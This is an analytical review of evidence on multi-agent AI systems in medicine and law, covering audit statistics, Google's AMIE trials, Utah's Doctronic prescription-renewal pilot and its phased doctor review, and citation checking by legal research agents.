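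Zhu and colleagues report that authority bias rises as discussion continues, from 35.30% of syntheses in the first round to 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. But ColaCare and MedAgents, which perform nearly all of these syntheses, stop when their agents agree, so the later figures describe only the cases on which the agents still disagreed. The published counts imply about 4,800 syntheses in the first round but only about 400 in the later two. The remaining cases may have been prone to authority bias from the beginning, which could explain much of the rise. The rise therefore doesn't establish that a longer discussion makes any particular case worse.

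### How far to trust the auditor

All these rates depend on Gemini-3-Flash's verdicts. To check them, Zhu and colleagues selected, for each failure, 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had not, 400 in all. Three clinicians judged each step without knowing the auditor's verdict, and their majority view served as the reference.

| Failure | Cases flagged | Flags upheld, of 20 | Failures missed, in 20 unflagged steps |
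|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported observation | 16.63% | 13 | 2 |
| Image or other input neglected | 4.59% | 17 | 0 |
| Unsuitable roles | 22.71% | 19 | 0 |
| Specialist knowledge unused | 42.73% | 12 | 0 |
| Initial views repeated | 98.42% | 17 | 2 |
| Conflicts unresolved | 9.33% | 14 | 0 |
| Correct minority suppressed | 5.11% | 14 | 0 |
| Authority bias | 28.76% | 13 | 0 |
| Contradictions overlooked | 5.48% | 17 | 1 |
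| Conclusion reversed between rounds | 18.53% | 16 | 1 |

Overall, the clinicians rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found 6 failures among the 200 unflagged steps. From these results, Zhu and colleagues calculate that the auditor detects an average of 96.5% of real failures (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves an average of 80.8% of sound steps unflagged (its specificity). They say the auditor rarely misses a failure.

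The sampling method undermines that description. By design, half the sampled steps were ones the auditor had flagged, but most failures are much rarer in the full audit. For example, the auditor checked 15,601 steps for suppression of a correct minority and flagged 728, or 4.7%. Its specificity for this failure in the validation sample was 77%, which means it raised false alarms on 23% of sound steps. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 3,000 steps in the full audit.

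A more useful figure is the 70% of flags (14 of 20) that the clinicians upheld. At that rate, about 510 of the audit's 728 flags were genuine failures, or 3.3% of all steps. But this excludes any failures the auditor missed. It left 14,873 steps unflagged, and the clinicians examined just 20 of these. They found no failures, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with failures in up to 14% of unflagged steps. If even 5% of the unflagged steps contained failures, the auditor would have missed about 744, more than it found, and its sensitivity would be 41% instead of the published 100%. At 14%, the true rate of minority suppression would be nearly 17% of all steps, so the validation can't show whether the problem is rare or fairly common.

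The published 5.11% cannot be corrected exactly, because it counts cases rather than steps and the clinicians did not judge whole cases. Its denominator also includes cases in which every agent agreed from the start, so there was no minority to suppress. A hospital would want to know how often a correct dissenter loses. That rate must be higher, because it is divided only by the number of cases with a correct dissenter. The audit's figures support this. The auditor found suppression in 3.75% of first-round syntheses but in 17% to 19% of the merging and decision steps in later rounds, which took place only when disagreement had persisted.

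For unsupported observations, the correction may even raise the reported rate. The auditor flagged 10.4% of the steps it checked. If 65% of those flags are right and 10% of the unflagged steps contain a missed error, as in the sample, the true rate is nearly 16%. That estimate relies heavily on two missed errors, so it is very uncertain.

The clinicians often disagreed with each other, too. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa score for more than two graders, was 0.50 for minority suppression and 0.41 for overlooked contradictions. Three clinicians can still reach a majority verdict when they disagree, but another three might well reach a different one.

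The audit may also be biased in favour of Gemini-3-Flash, which was both the auditor and one of the audited models. Working alone, Gemini-3-Flash answered 245 of the 300 image questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 244. Yet the auditor flagged unsupported observations in 8% of the multi-agent cases that ran on Gemini and 15% of those that ran on GPT-5.2. Gemini may describe images more accurately, or the auditor may miss some of the Gemini agents' errors because it misreads the images in the same way. Li and colleagues describe this danger of shared blind spots. A second audit with a different model would help to distinguish between these explanations.

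Despite these problems, the audit is good evidence that the failures exist. Clinicians upheld a majority of the sampled flags for each of the ten failures, and the published cases show how each arises. The percentages are much less reliable. They also do not measure harm to patients, because a run can contain several of these failures and still end with the right answer.

### When several agents beat one

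Zhu and colleagues also gave the same 600 questions to each model on its own, with instructions to act as a medical expert and answer directly. Adding up their published results, the single models were 73.7% accurate. Five of the six multi-agent systems scored between 73.3% and 74.3%, and HealthcareAgent scored 70.2%. In 144 comparisons, each between a system and the model it ran on for one dataset, the system did better in 57, worse in 70 and equally well in 17.

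Many of these differences are probably noise. MDAgents running on Gemini-3-Flash scored 97% on SLAKE, against 93% for Gemini alone, but it had classified 99 of the 100 questions as easy and sent them to a single agent. Nearly all of the four-point difference must therefore come from the wording of the instructions or from chance, rather than from collaboration. Other differences of this size in the results may have the same causes.

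The clearest gains came with particular combinations of model and dataset. All six systems raised Gemini's score by 3 to 7 points on MedXpertQA and by 3 to 10 on VQA-RAD, but they lowered GPT-5.2's score on PubMedQA by 5 to 10 points. Across all six datasets, GPT-5.2 alone was more accurate than any of the systems built on it. No system was reliably better, so a hospital could not choose one by its average score and expect it to help with a different model or kind of question.

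This result fits what the auditor found in the traces. MAC needed more than one round in only about 10% of cases, because its supervisor found immediate agreement in the rest. Copies of one model usually start with the same answer, and if they repeat it, discussion has little chance to correct mistakes.

Agents might do better if they divided the work and used tools. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose systems that can browse the web, run code and edit files. Manus is a commercial product that separates planning, execution and verification. OpenManus, its open-source counterpart, ran on Llama-4, a model Meta has since replaced.

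In AgentClinic's simulated consultations based on exam questions, Llama-4 alone diagnosed 51.4% of cases correctly, and the unmodified OpenManus diagnosed 48.1%. OpenManus reached 56.5% when instructed to act as a physician's assistant and 60.3% when also encouraged to use its tools, but even 60.3% was not significantly better than Llama-4's result. On consultations based on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, the best version of OpenManus scored 28.0%, again not a significant improvement over Llama-4.

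On a set of 862 difficult medical questions, OpenManus answered 30.3% correctly, significantly more than Llama-4 (23.2%) and about the same as GPT-4.1 alone (28.8%). Manus answered only 16.1% correctly. Because OpenManus could look things up, its gain over Llama-4 may come more from access to information than from the division of labour. Testing this would require a comparison with Llama-4 using the same tools.

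OpenManus processed about 106 times as much text per question as Llama-4 and took 20 seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second for Llama-4. In the exam-based consultations, its most accurate version processed nearly 12 times as much text and took 69 seconds, compared with 32. Liu and colleagues also report that the system's own safeguards removed 89.9% of its hallucinations, but that hallucinations remained common.

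### Dividing a stroke decision into steps

The strongest medical evidence for a multi-agent design comes from a pipeline with a much narrower task. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the choice of treatment after an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood supply to part of the brain. Doctors must quickly choose among a drug that dissolves the clot, a procedure to remove it, and standard medical treatment, or recognise that the patient has another condition.

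In the pipeline, DeepSeek-R1 first condensed the patient's notes. A model then reasoned through four steps that doctors had derived from clinical guidelines and chose from a fixed list of the four possible conclusions. For comparison, the same model received the case and wrote its recommendation freely. The main tests used 1,776 past cases from two Chinese hospitals and 144 published case reports.

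The pipeline improved the treatment recommendations of every model tested. For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy across the pooled cases rose from 68.5% to 83.0%. Averaged across models, hallucinations fell from 33.6% to 20.6% of cases, and important omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. DeepSeek-R1's output still contained a hallucination in 10.9% of cases. The models are now several generations old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current ones.

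Yan and colleagues then measured each component's contribution. Guided reasoning raised treatment accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points, the fixed list of answers by 3.8, and the summary by 0.6. The researchers call all three components agents, but one model could follow the guided steps and choose from the list in a single call. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from medical guidance and a well-defined choice, and little from dividing the work among agents.

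The results differed for a second task, classifying the cause of the stroke. The summary raised accuracy by 4.1 points and the fixed list lowered it by 5.1. A component that helps with one decision can harm another, even for the same patient.

The study also tested whether the output helped doctors. Twelve doctors assessed written cases based on 161 newly admitted patients, some with DeepSeek-R1's recommendations and reasoning and some without. Their treatment decisions were correct 88.6% of the time with this help and 73.1% without it, and the least experienced doctors tended to gain most. But they worked without the pressure of an emergency department. No doctor received the output of a single model working without the pipeline, so the trial supports giving doctors assistance but provides no evidence that the assistance should come from several agents.

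The reported statistics also contain a discrepancy. Yan and colleagues state that a single doctor assessed each case once, which would give 161 decisions. They report that help multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.27 to 3.60. With only 161 decisions, the interval would run from roughly 1.2 to 6.7. The published interval is consistent with about 2,000 decisions, as if all twelve doctors had judged every case. The benefit would probably remain in either case, but its size is much less certain if there were only 161 decisions.

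Dividing the work doesn't by itself make a system accurate. HealthcareAgent separates the analysis of a case from the checks for ethics, emergencies and errors, and it was the least accurate system in the audit. Its checks are the same for every question, whereas the stroke pipeline's steps contain specific knowledge of how to choose a treatment. A hospital that wants to know whether it needs several agents should therefore compare them with a single model that has the same guidelines, tools and answer options, and the same total number of attempts at each case.

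## Doctors supervising agents: Google's AMIE and Utah's prescription pilot

A doctor can supervise a medical AI system by signing off on every output or by reviewing a sample. Google has tested sign-off in simulated consultations with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which interviews patients by text chat. In Utah, the company Doctronic is renewing real prescriptions under an agreement with the state. Doctors sign off on every renewal at first, and the pilot moves in stages to reviewing only a sample.

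### Three agents and a doctor's approval

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a version called guardrailed AMIE, which takes a patient's history but leaves all individual medical advice to a doctor. Three agents do the work, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced:

- The dialogue agent interviews the patient. It takes a general history, draws up a list of possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to choose between them. It then summarises what it has learned and invites corrections.
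- The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient receives it. If a reply contains a diagnosis or a personal recommendation, the agent rewrites it, with up to three attempts.
- The note agent turns the transcript into a standard clinical note with an assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

The doctor sees the transcript, the note and the draft message on one screen and can edit the note and message. They then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. Comparing the note with the transcript can reveal a symptom that the note agent left out. But the transcript may also lack a symptom, such as arm pain, if the dialogue agent never asked about it.

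In a test of this arrangement, patient actors performed each of 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants often work under a doctor's supervision. Like AMIE, the human groups had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Experienced doctors then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and another group of doctors rated the results.

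| Result | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

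AMIE did well, but the task was designed for it. Doctors don't normally interview patients by text while withholding their opinions, and none of the clinicians had training in this. Vedadi and colleagues, all Google employees, warn against treating the results as a measure of how these professions perform at work. Some of the scoring is also uncertain. A language model graded the diagnoses, and a single rater decided whether each consultation contained individual advice. When three raters had labelled earlier AMIE conversations for such advice, they agreed on only 80% of the replies.

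### What the doctors' review added

The reviewing doctors accepted AMIE's message in 93.3% of scenarios, but the independent raters considered the doctors' decision appropriate in only half of the scenarios. In 43.3%, the raters thought the doctor had not edited the message properly, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information to decide.

The doctors' edits also did not reliably improve AMIE's diagnoses. They improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13. By contrast, edits improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 scenarios. This may be partly because AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so there were fewer errors to correct and a greater chance that an edit would make the diagnosis worse. The reviewers and the raters may also have disagreed about what a good answer looked like.

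The review was more useful against hallucinations, which AMIE produced about as often as the human groups misremembered details. In one case, AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewing doctors consistently corrected such errors, but this finding comes from reading examples, not from a measured detection rate. The doctors also often added advice to seek more urgent care. The study therefore supports sign-off as a way to remove statements that contradict the transcript, but gives little reason to expect it to improve diagnosis.

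Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. That saving is modest, and the doctors found the reviews demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

Automation bias, the tendency to approve what a machine proposes without enough checking, could weaken sign-off. The AMIE study can't measure this bias because the reviewers didn't know which notes came from a machine. They accepted messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants as often as the machine's. A doctor in a clinic would know the source and might approve hundreds of sound drafts before a dangerous one arrived. If the doctor then approved that draft without enough checking, the result would be a false consensus between doctor and machine. A hospital could measure this risk by inserting drafts with known errors and counting how many its doctors catch.

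### AMIE with 100 patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. One hundred adults talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Their clinicians received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

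This version of AMIE had no guardrail against diagnosis. At the end of the conversation, it told patients which conditions they might have and suggested that they discuss them with their clinician. Brodeur and colleagues describe a single agent that moves through five phases, so the study does not test a division of labour among agents. It does not test sign-off either, because a doctor instead watched every conversation live through screen sharing, which is far too expensive for routine use. The doctor had to interrupt if there was a danger of harm, if the interaction seriously distressed the patient, or if the patient asked to stop.

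No doctor stopped any of the 100 conversations, though the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The supervisor added something three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. The study therefore does not show whether AMIE would recognise a heart attack.

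Eight weeks after the visits, three doctors used the medical records to establish a final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 90% of cases. The diagnosis was among the first three in 75% and at the top in 56%.

These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the researchers compared AMIE's suggestions with a clinician's judgement. Most of the clinicians who returned surveys had read those suggestions before seeing the patient. If the suggestions influenced them, AMIE helped set the standard it was measured against. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in the cases without a confirming test, although those cases may have been easier.

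Other doctors, who did not know the source of each plan, rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as the clinicians'. They preferred the clinicians' plans for practicality and cost. The clinicians had important advantages, since they could examine patients, read their records and consult AMIE's transcript. After 50 conversations, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays.

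In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they reported having had no chance to read AMIE's output before the visit. A safeguard that depends on busy clinicians reading that output can therefore fail because they lack time. AMIE's confidence also rose during a conversation whether or not its diagnosis was right, so a clinic could not use that confidence to decide which cases needed a doctor. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial, which should provide the comparison group that this study lacked.

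### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah can temporarily waive some of its rules so that companies can test AI under state monitoring. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's software authorise prescription renewals during a 12-month pilot, with one possible extension. The state announced the pilot in January 2026.

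A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software checks a prescription database for more recent prescriptions. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

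Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, describes "a multi-agent AI system" but doesn't explain what each agent does or how the agents are connected. The state's experts may know more, but an outside reader can't tell from the proposal how one agent's mistake would affect the others. Under the proposal, a language model would review every conversation. That could catch some errors, but Li and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots applies if the reviewer comes from the same model family as the agents.

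The software may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment. Press reports described tighter limits than the agreement contains. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes pain management drugs, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that it excludes higher-risk drugs and those that need regular laboratory monitoring. But the agreement's list of 192 drugs includes ibuprofen and several other painkillers. It also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests. Renewing a blood thinner for a patient who has begun to bleed internally is much more dangerous than renewing vitamin D for someone who no longer needs it.

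The software must refer to a doctor any case that falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex, contains conflicting information or raises a safety concern. A newer prescription with a different dose also triggers a referral. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time. Some of these triggers work only if the software asks the right question and the patient answers it accurately. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records.

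Doctors' supervision decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Renewals | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients in total, as does *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. The difference is large because the agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If each of the 250 patients had one renewal, the reviewed renewals would average about 1.3 for each of the 192 drugs.

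Doctronic is responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and anyone the system harms can still sue the company. Doctronic also agreed to cover claims against the two state agencies arising from its work. The state has promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as that doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The agreement doesn't divide responsibility between the company and a doctor who approves a harmful renewal, so a court would probably have to.

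Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It added that the system must show consistent safety before each new phase. However, the agreement lists what Doctronic will measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but does not set a score that would count as safe.

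About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its software and doctors above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the state considers harm to typical users unlikely because of the pilot's safeguards. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

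The absence of serious incidents reflects the doctors' checks as well as the software's performance, because a doctor who blocks a dangerous renewal may prevent an incident. Before moving to phase 2, the state needs to know how many dangerous renewals the doctors blocked and how serious the consequences would have been.

### What agreement with a clinician shows

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a comparison of its software with clinicians in 500 urgent care visits by video or phone. According to the company's proposal, the software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, an expert review judged the software superior in 36.1% of cases.

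The study wasn't independent. Its authors include Doctronic's two founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, and Becker's Hospital Review describes the visits as cases that the company reviewed. The proposal doesn't name the experts who judged the disagreements or report how often they preferred the clinician, so the 36.1% figure (about 34 visits) doesn't show which side did better overall.

Even an independent comparison of this kind would show only how often the software agrees with clinicians. That is useful for finding unusual behaviour, but both could be wrong. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine, for example, the software and the clinician may both miss a dangerous interaction. The near-total agreement on treatment also needs explaining, because the diagnoses differed in 19% of visits. Many minor illnesses call for the same treatment, which could explain it, but so could a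 loose definition of agreement.

The comparison also has the wrong operational profile, because it used urgent care visits, where the clinician has to find out what is wrong. Renewing a prescription mainly requires checking whether anything has changed that makes a familiar drug unsafe. A system could be good at diagnosis without being good at this check.

Utah has released data from the pilot's first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor did not approve a renewal, that doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed it. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal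 appropriate.

The 97% figure comes from a one-sided procedure. A second doctor could change a disagreement to an agreement, but nobody rechecked the renewals the first doctor had approved, which could include dangers that doctor missed. Some of the first doctor's doubts may not have reflected software errors, because one more answer from the patient might have resolved them. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review. That review will be most informative if it includes approved renewals and its doctors form their own opinions before seeing the software's recommendations.

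### How much 250 reviews can show

Suppose the software makes a serious error once in every 1,000 renewals, and that errors occur independently. The chance that 250 reviewed renewals contain none is

0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78.

So phase 1 would have a 78% chance of ending without a serious error, even though 10,000 renewals would contain about ten. If phase 2 adds another 1,000 renewals, the chance of no serious errors in either phase is still 29%. With 95% confidence, 250 renewals without a serious error show only that the serious error rate is below about 1.2%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such renewals.

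This calculation assumes that the doctors notice every serious error in the renewals they review. If they notice only half, the chance that they report none in the first 250 rises to 88%. Automation bias during sign-off therefore lets harmful renewals through and also makes the software appear safer just when the state is deciding whether to reduce supervision.

Sampled review can reveal common faults quickly and takes only a small fraction of the doctors' time, but it offers little protection against rare and severe ones. If the software issued 10,000 renewals a month in phase 3, ten of them with serious errors, a random 5% sample would miss all ten in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample in about 35%. When a reviewer did find an error, the patient might already have taken the drug. But if a software update caused a fault in 2% of renewals, a 5% sample would contain about ten of the faulty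 renewals in the first month.

This suggests matching supervision to the drug. Sampled review could be adequate for vitamin D or an antihistamine, where errors are rarely serious and easy to reverse. The case for continued sign-off is much stronger for blood thinners, at least until there is enough evidence about those drugs specifically. The Utah agreement instead moves every drug on its list through the same three phases.

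### Systems without a reviewing doctor and the FDA

Some health assistants answer the public directly. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* describes a Google system with three specialist agents. One analyses data from wearable devices and health records, another applies medical knowledge to the user's circumstances, and the third coaches the user towards health goals. If the first agent misinterprets a change in heart rate, the other two may give convincing advice based on the mistake. It is then left to the user to catch it, and Brodeur and colleagues conclude from earlier research that developers cannot assume patients will be able to do so.

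The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, and it would be hard to apply to prescription renewals that go to a pharmacy before any doctor has reviewed them.

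So far, however, the FDA has not intervened in Utah's pilot. In January 2026 it declined to comment and said the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that by July the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The FDA has not approved the pilot or assessed whether the software is safe. Utah's agreement leaves federal law in force, and Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency could continue to defer to the state or could later require Doctronic to comply with federal rules.

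## Legal research agents and the checking of citations

A legal research system must find the law that answers a question and cite the cases, statutes or other sources that support its answer. Readers use those citations to check the answer, so a false citation is a serious fault even when the answer is right. Some developers therefore use separate agents to search, judge the results, and audit the citations. In tests, this has improved the citations more than the answers, and automatic checkers still miss errors that a lawyer has to find.

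### How L-MARS researches a question

Yuan and Wang (2026), in *L-MARS*, describe an open system with four agents:

- The query agent turns the user's question into search queries and notes which jurisdiction and period matter.
- The search agent looks on the web, in the user's own documents, and in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions.
- The judge agent decides whether the results are sufficient. It checks that they support an answer, come from the right jurisdiction and period, and don't contradict one another. If they fall short, it asks for another search.
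- The summary agent writes the answer and attaches a source to each factual claim.

Suppose a tenant in California asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit to pay for repainting, and the search returns a guide to New York law. The judge agent should reject the guide and request the California statute. Without a judge agent, the summary agent would receive the New York guide and might base its answer on it.

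A verifier then audits the finished answer. It breaks the answer into claims, opens the source cited for each one, and decides whether that source supports the claim. It may not use anything else the search returned, so a true claim still fails if the cited source doesn't support it. In the audit, the system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and the verifier on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reduces the risk that both miss the same errors.

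The published code is simpler than this description. Its query agent passes on the user's question unchanged, and its judge is instructed mainly to check whether at least one result states a rule that addresses the question. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether splitting a legal question helps.

*LawCompass* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system for Chinese legal research. A planner splits the question into three to five subtasks, other agents research these in parallel, and a final agent merges their findings into a report. The agents are instructed to cite only from a numbered list of retrieved sources. This prevents invented cases if the agents comply, though they may still misdescribe the cases they cite.

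The evaluation of LawCompass didn't measure how often that happens. It covered users' opinions and the relevance of search results for 20 questions. Users without a legal background rated their trust in the evidence 4.5 out of 5, while those with one rated it 3.8. Since people without legal training are less likely to notice a misdescribed case, their higher rating is poor evidence of accuracy.

### Better citations without better answers

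Yuan and Wang first tested L-MARS on 594 multiple-choice questions from past US bar exams, without the judge agent and using the older GPT-4o-mini. The model alone answered 55.2% correctly. L-MARS scored 55.9% with one search engine and 54.4% with another, so searching made almost no difference. Bar exam questions mostly test whether a candidate can apply a rule, which takes more than finding it.

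They then audited the citations on 100 of these questions, using GPT-5.4-mini:

| System | Correct answers | Claims fully supported by their source | Claims not supported by their source | Claims without a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 74% | 0% | 0% | 98.9% |
| One search, then answer | 71% | 10.9% | 51.4% | 34.3% |
| L-MARS with judge | 76% | 23.7% | 54.1% | 13.2% |
| L-MARS with link repair | 69% | 23.4% | 36.5% | 36.6% |

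The remaining claims had partial support or a link that the verifier couldn't open. With only 100 questions, the differences in correct answers could be due to chance. The improvement in citations from the single search to the version with a judge is statistically significant, but even in that version, only 27% of the claims with a cited source were fully supported by it.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the judge, because L-MARS with the judge made an average of 2.66 searches per question, compared with one for the simpler system. Yuan and Wang don't report a test that gives the simpler system the same number of searches.

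The version with link repair tried to replace unreachable links after the first draft. This reduced unreachable links from 2.4% to 0.9% of claims, but often by deleting citations it couldn't repair. Its overall citation score was not significantly better. One component chose a different search strategy for each type of failure. Replacing it with a single generic search made no measurable difference.

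The judge didn't help on a second set of 50 questions about recent legal changes either. The cited source fully supported 75% of claims when the system searched once before answering, and 74% with the judge. GPT-5.4-mini with its built-in web search answered 90% of the questions correctly, the same as the single-search system, but only 23% of its cited claims were fully supported.

These percentages depend on the verifier. A second language model agreed with it fairly well (kappa 0.68), but agreement with a human reviewer on 65 claims fell below the threshold of 0.55 that Yuan and Wang had set in advance. They therefore ask readers to trust the comparisons between systems more than any single percentage. The tests also provide little evidence about citations to cases, because neither set of questions required them. Yuan and Wang turned off the CourtListener search for this reason, and the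 audit mostly covered links to web pages.

### Agents in commercial research tools

In its announcement *LexisNexis Unveils Next-Generation Protégé General AI*, LexisNexis (2025), one of the two largest legal database companies, describes a multi-agent system with an orchestrator and three research agents. One research agent splits the user's request into legal questions and answers them from the company's database, another searches the web, and the third works on the customer's documents. Another agent checks citations with Shepard's, the company's service for tracking how later courts have treated a case. LexisNexis has since added agents that draft contracts, motions and briefs.

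The announcement states that the citation agent will "verify and link recognized legal citations". This could catch a citation to a case that doesn't exist, but the announcement doesn't claim that the agent reads each case to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The announcement also gives no error rate.

It is less clear whether CoCounsel Legal, from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, uses multiple agents. In March 2026 the company called the rebuilt product a "legal agent", in the singular, with access to Westlaw (Thomson Reuters, 2026). In April it described a platform, built with Anthropic's toolkit for making agents, that plans, selects tools and retrieves legal material. A single agent could do all of this, so these descriptions don't establish that CoCounsel is a multi-agent system.

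The best-known independent results concern earlier products. A Stanford team led by Varun Magesh found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in Lexis+ AI and in Thomson Reuters' AI tools for Westlaw and Practical Law. Both companies have since announced new designs and newer models, so the rates for the current tools could be higher or lower.

Yuan and Wang contrast the Stanford range with the 2.4% of L-MARS claims that had an unreachable link. The comparison makes L-MARS look better than it should, because citations can fail in other ways and L-MARS took its links from a search engine that returns real pages. More than half of the L-MARS claims cited a page that opened but didn't support them.

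### Invented cases, wrong references and misdescribed cases

Citation errors differ in how easy they are to find and how much damage they do. A brief that lawyers submitted in an insurance dispute in April 2025 contained several kinds of error, according to the sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), from a federal court in California.

A search exposes an invented case because the case doesn't exist. The brief cited *Booth v. Allstate* for the rule that an insurer can't use legal privilege to hide evidence of bad faith, but no such decision could be found.

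In a wrong reference, the case is real but the volume, name or page is wrong. The brief, for example, cited page 119 of one decision for a passage on page 123. An error like this wastes the reader's time but may leave the argument sound.

The most dangerous error is citing a real case for something it doesn't say, because a search for the case's name and number will still find it. One brief attributed a long and very helpful quotation to *National Steel Products*, a real decision that doesn't contain it.

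In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often ChatGPT makes the more obvious of these errors. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the free version's default. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted those to cases that don't exist or whose names don't match the reference.

About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but was 6.57% with the newer GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since superseded. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to check. The true error rates are higher because the count left out real cases that the models misdescribed.

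### How many errors survive an automatic check

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can find bad citations. They built a set of 1,300 short texts, of which 1,000 come from appeal briefs filed before 2022. Half of these contain planted errors, such as an invented reference, a wrong page, an altered quotation or a reversed conclusion. The other 300 texts are statements by language models about what a case decided, most of them wrong. About a quarter of the set's 4,499 citations are bad.

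The main checker is a single agent, so this was not a test of a multi-agent system. The agent lists every citation, quotation and claim in the text and marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It then takes up to 30 steps to look up cases in CourtListener, read the opinions and search the web, updating the list after each step.

Two numbers describe its performance. Precision is the share of its warnings that are right, and recall is the share of all bad citations that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

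F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A checker that flags every citation has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that flags only the most blatant inventions has high precision but poor recall. Anthropic's general-purpose agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had the best F1 score, at 68.8%.

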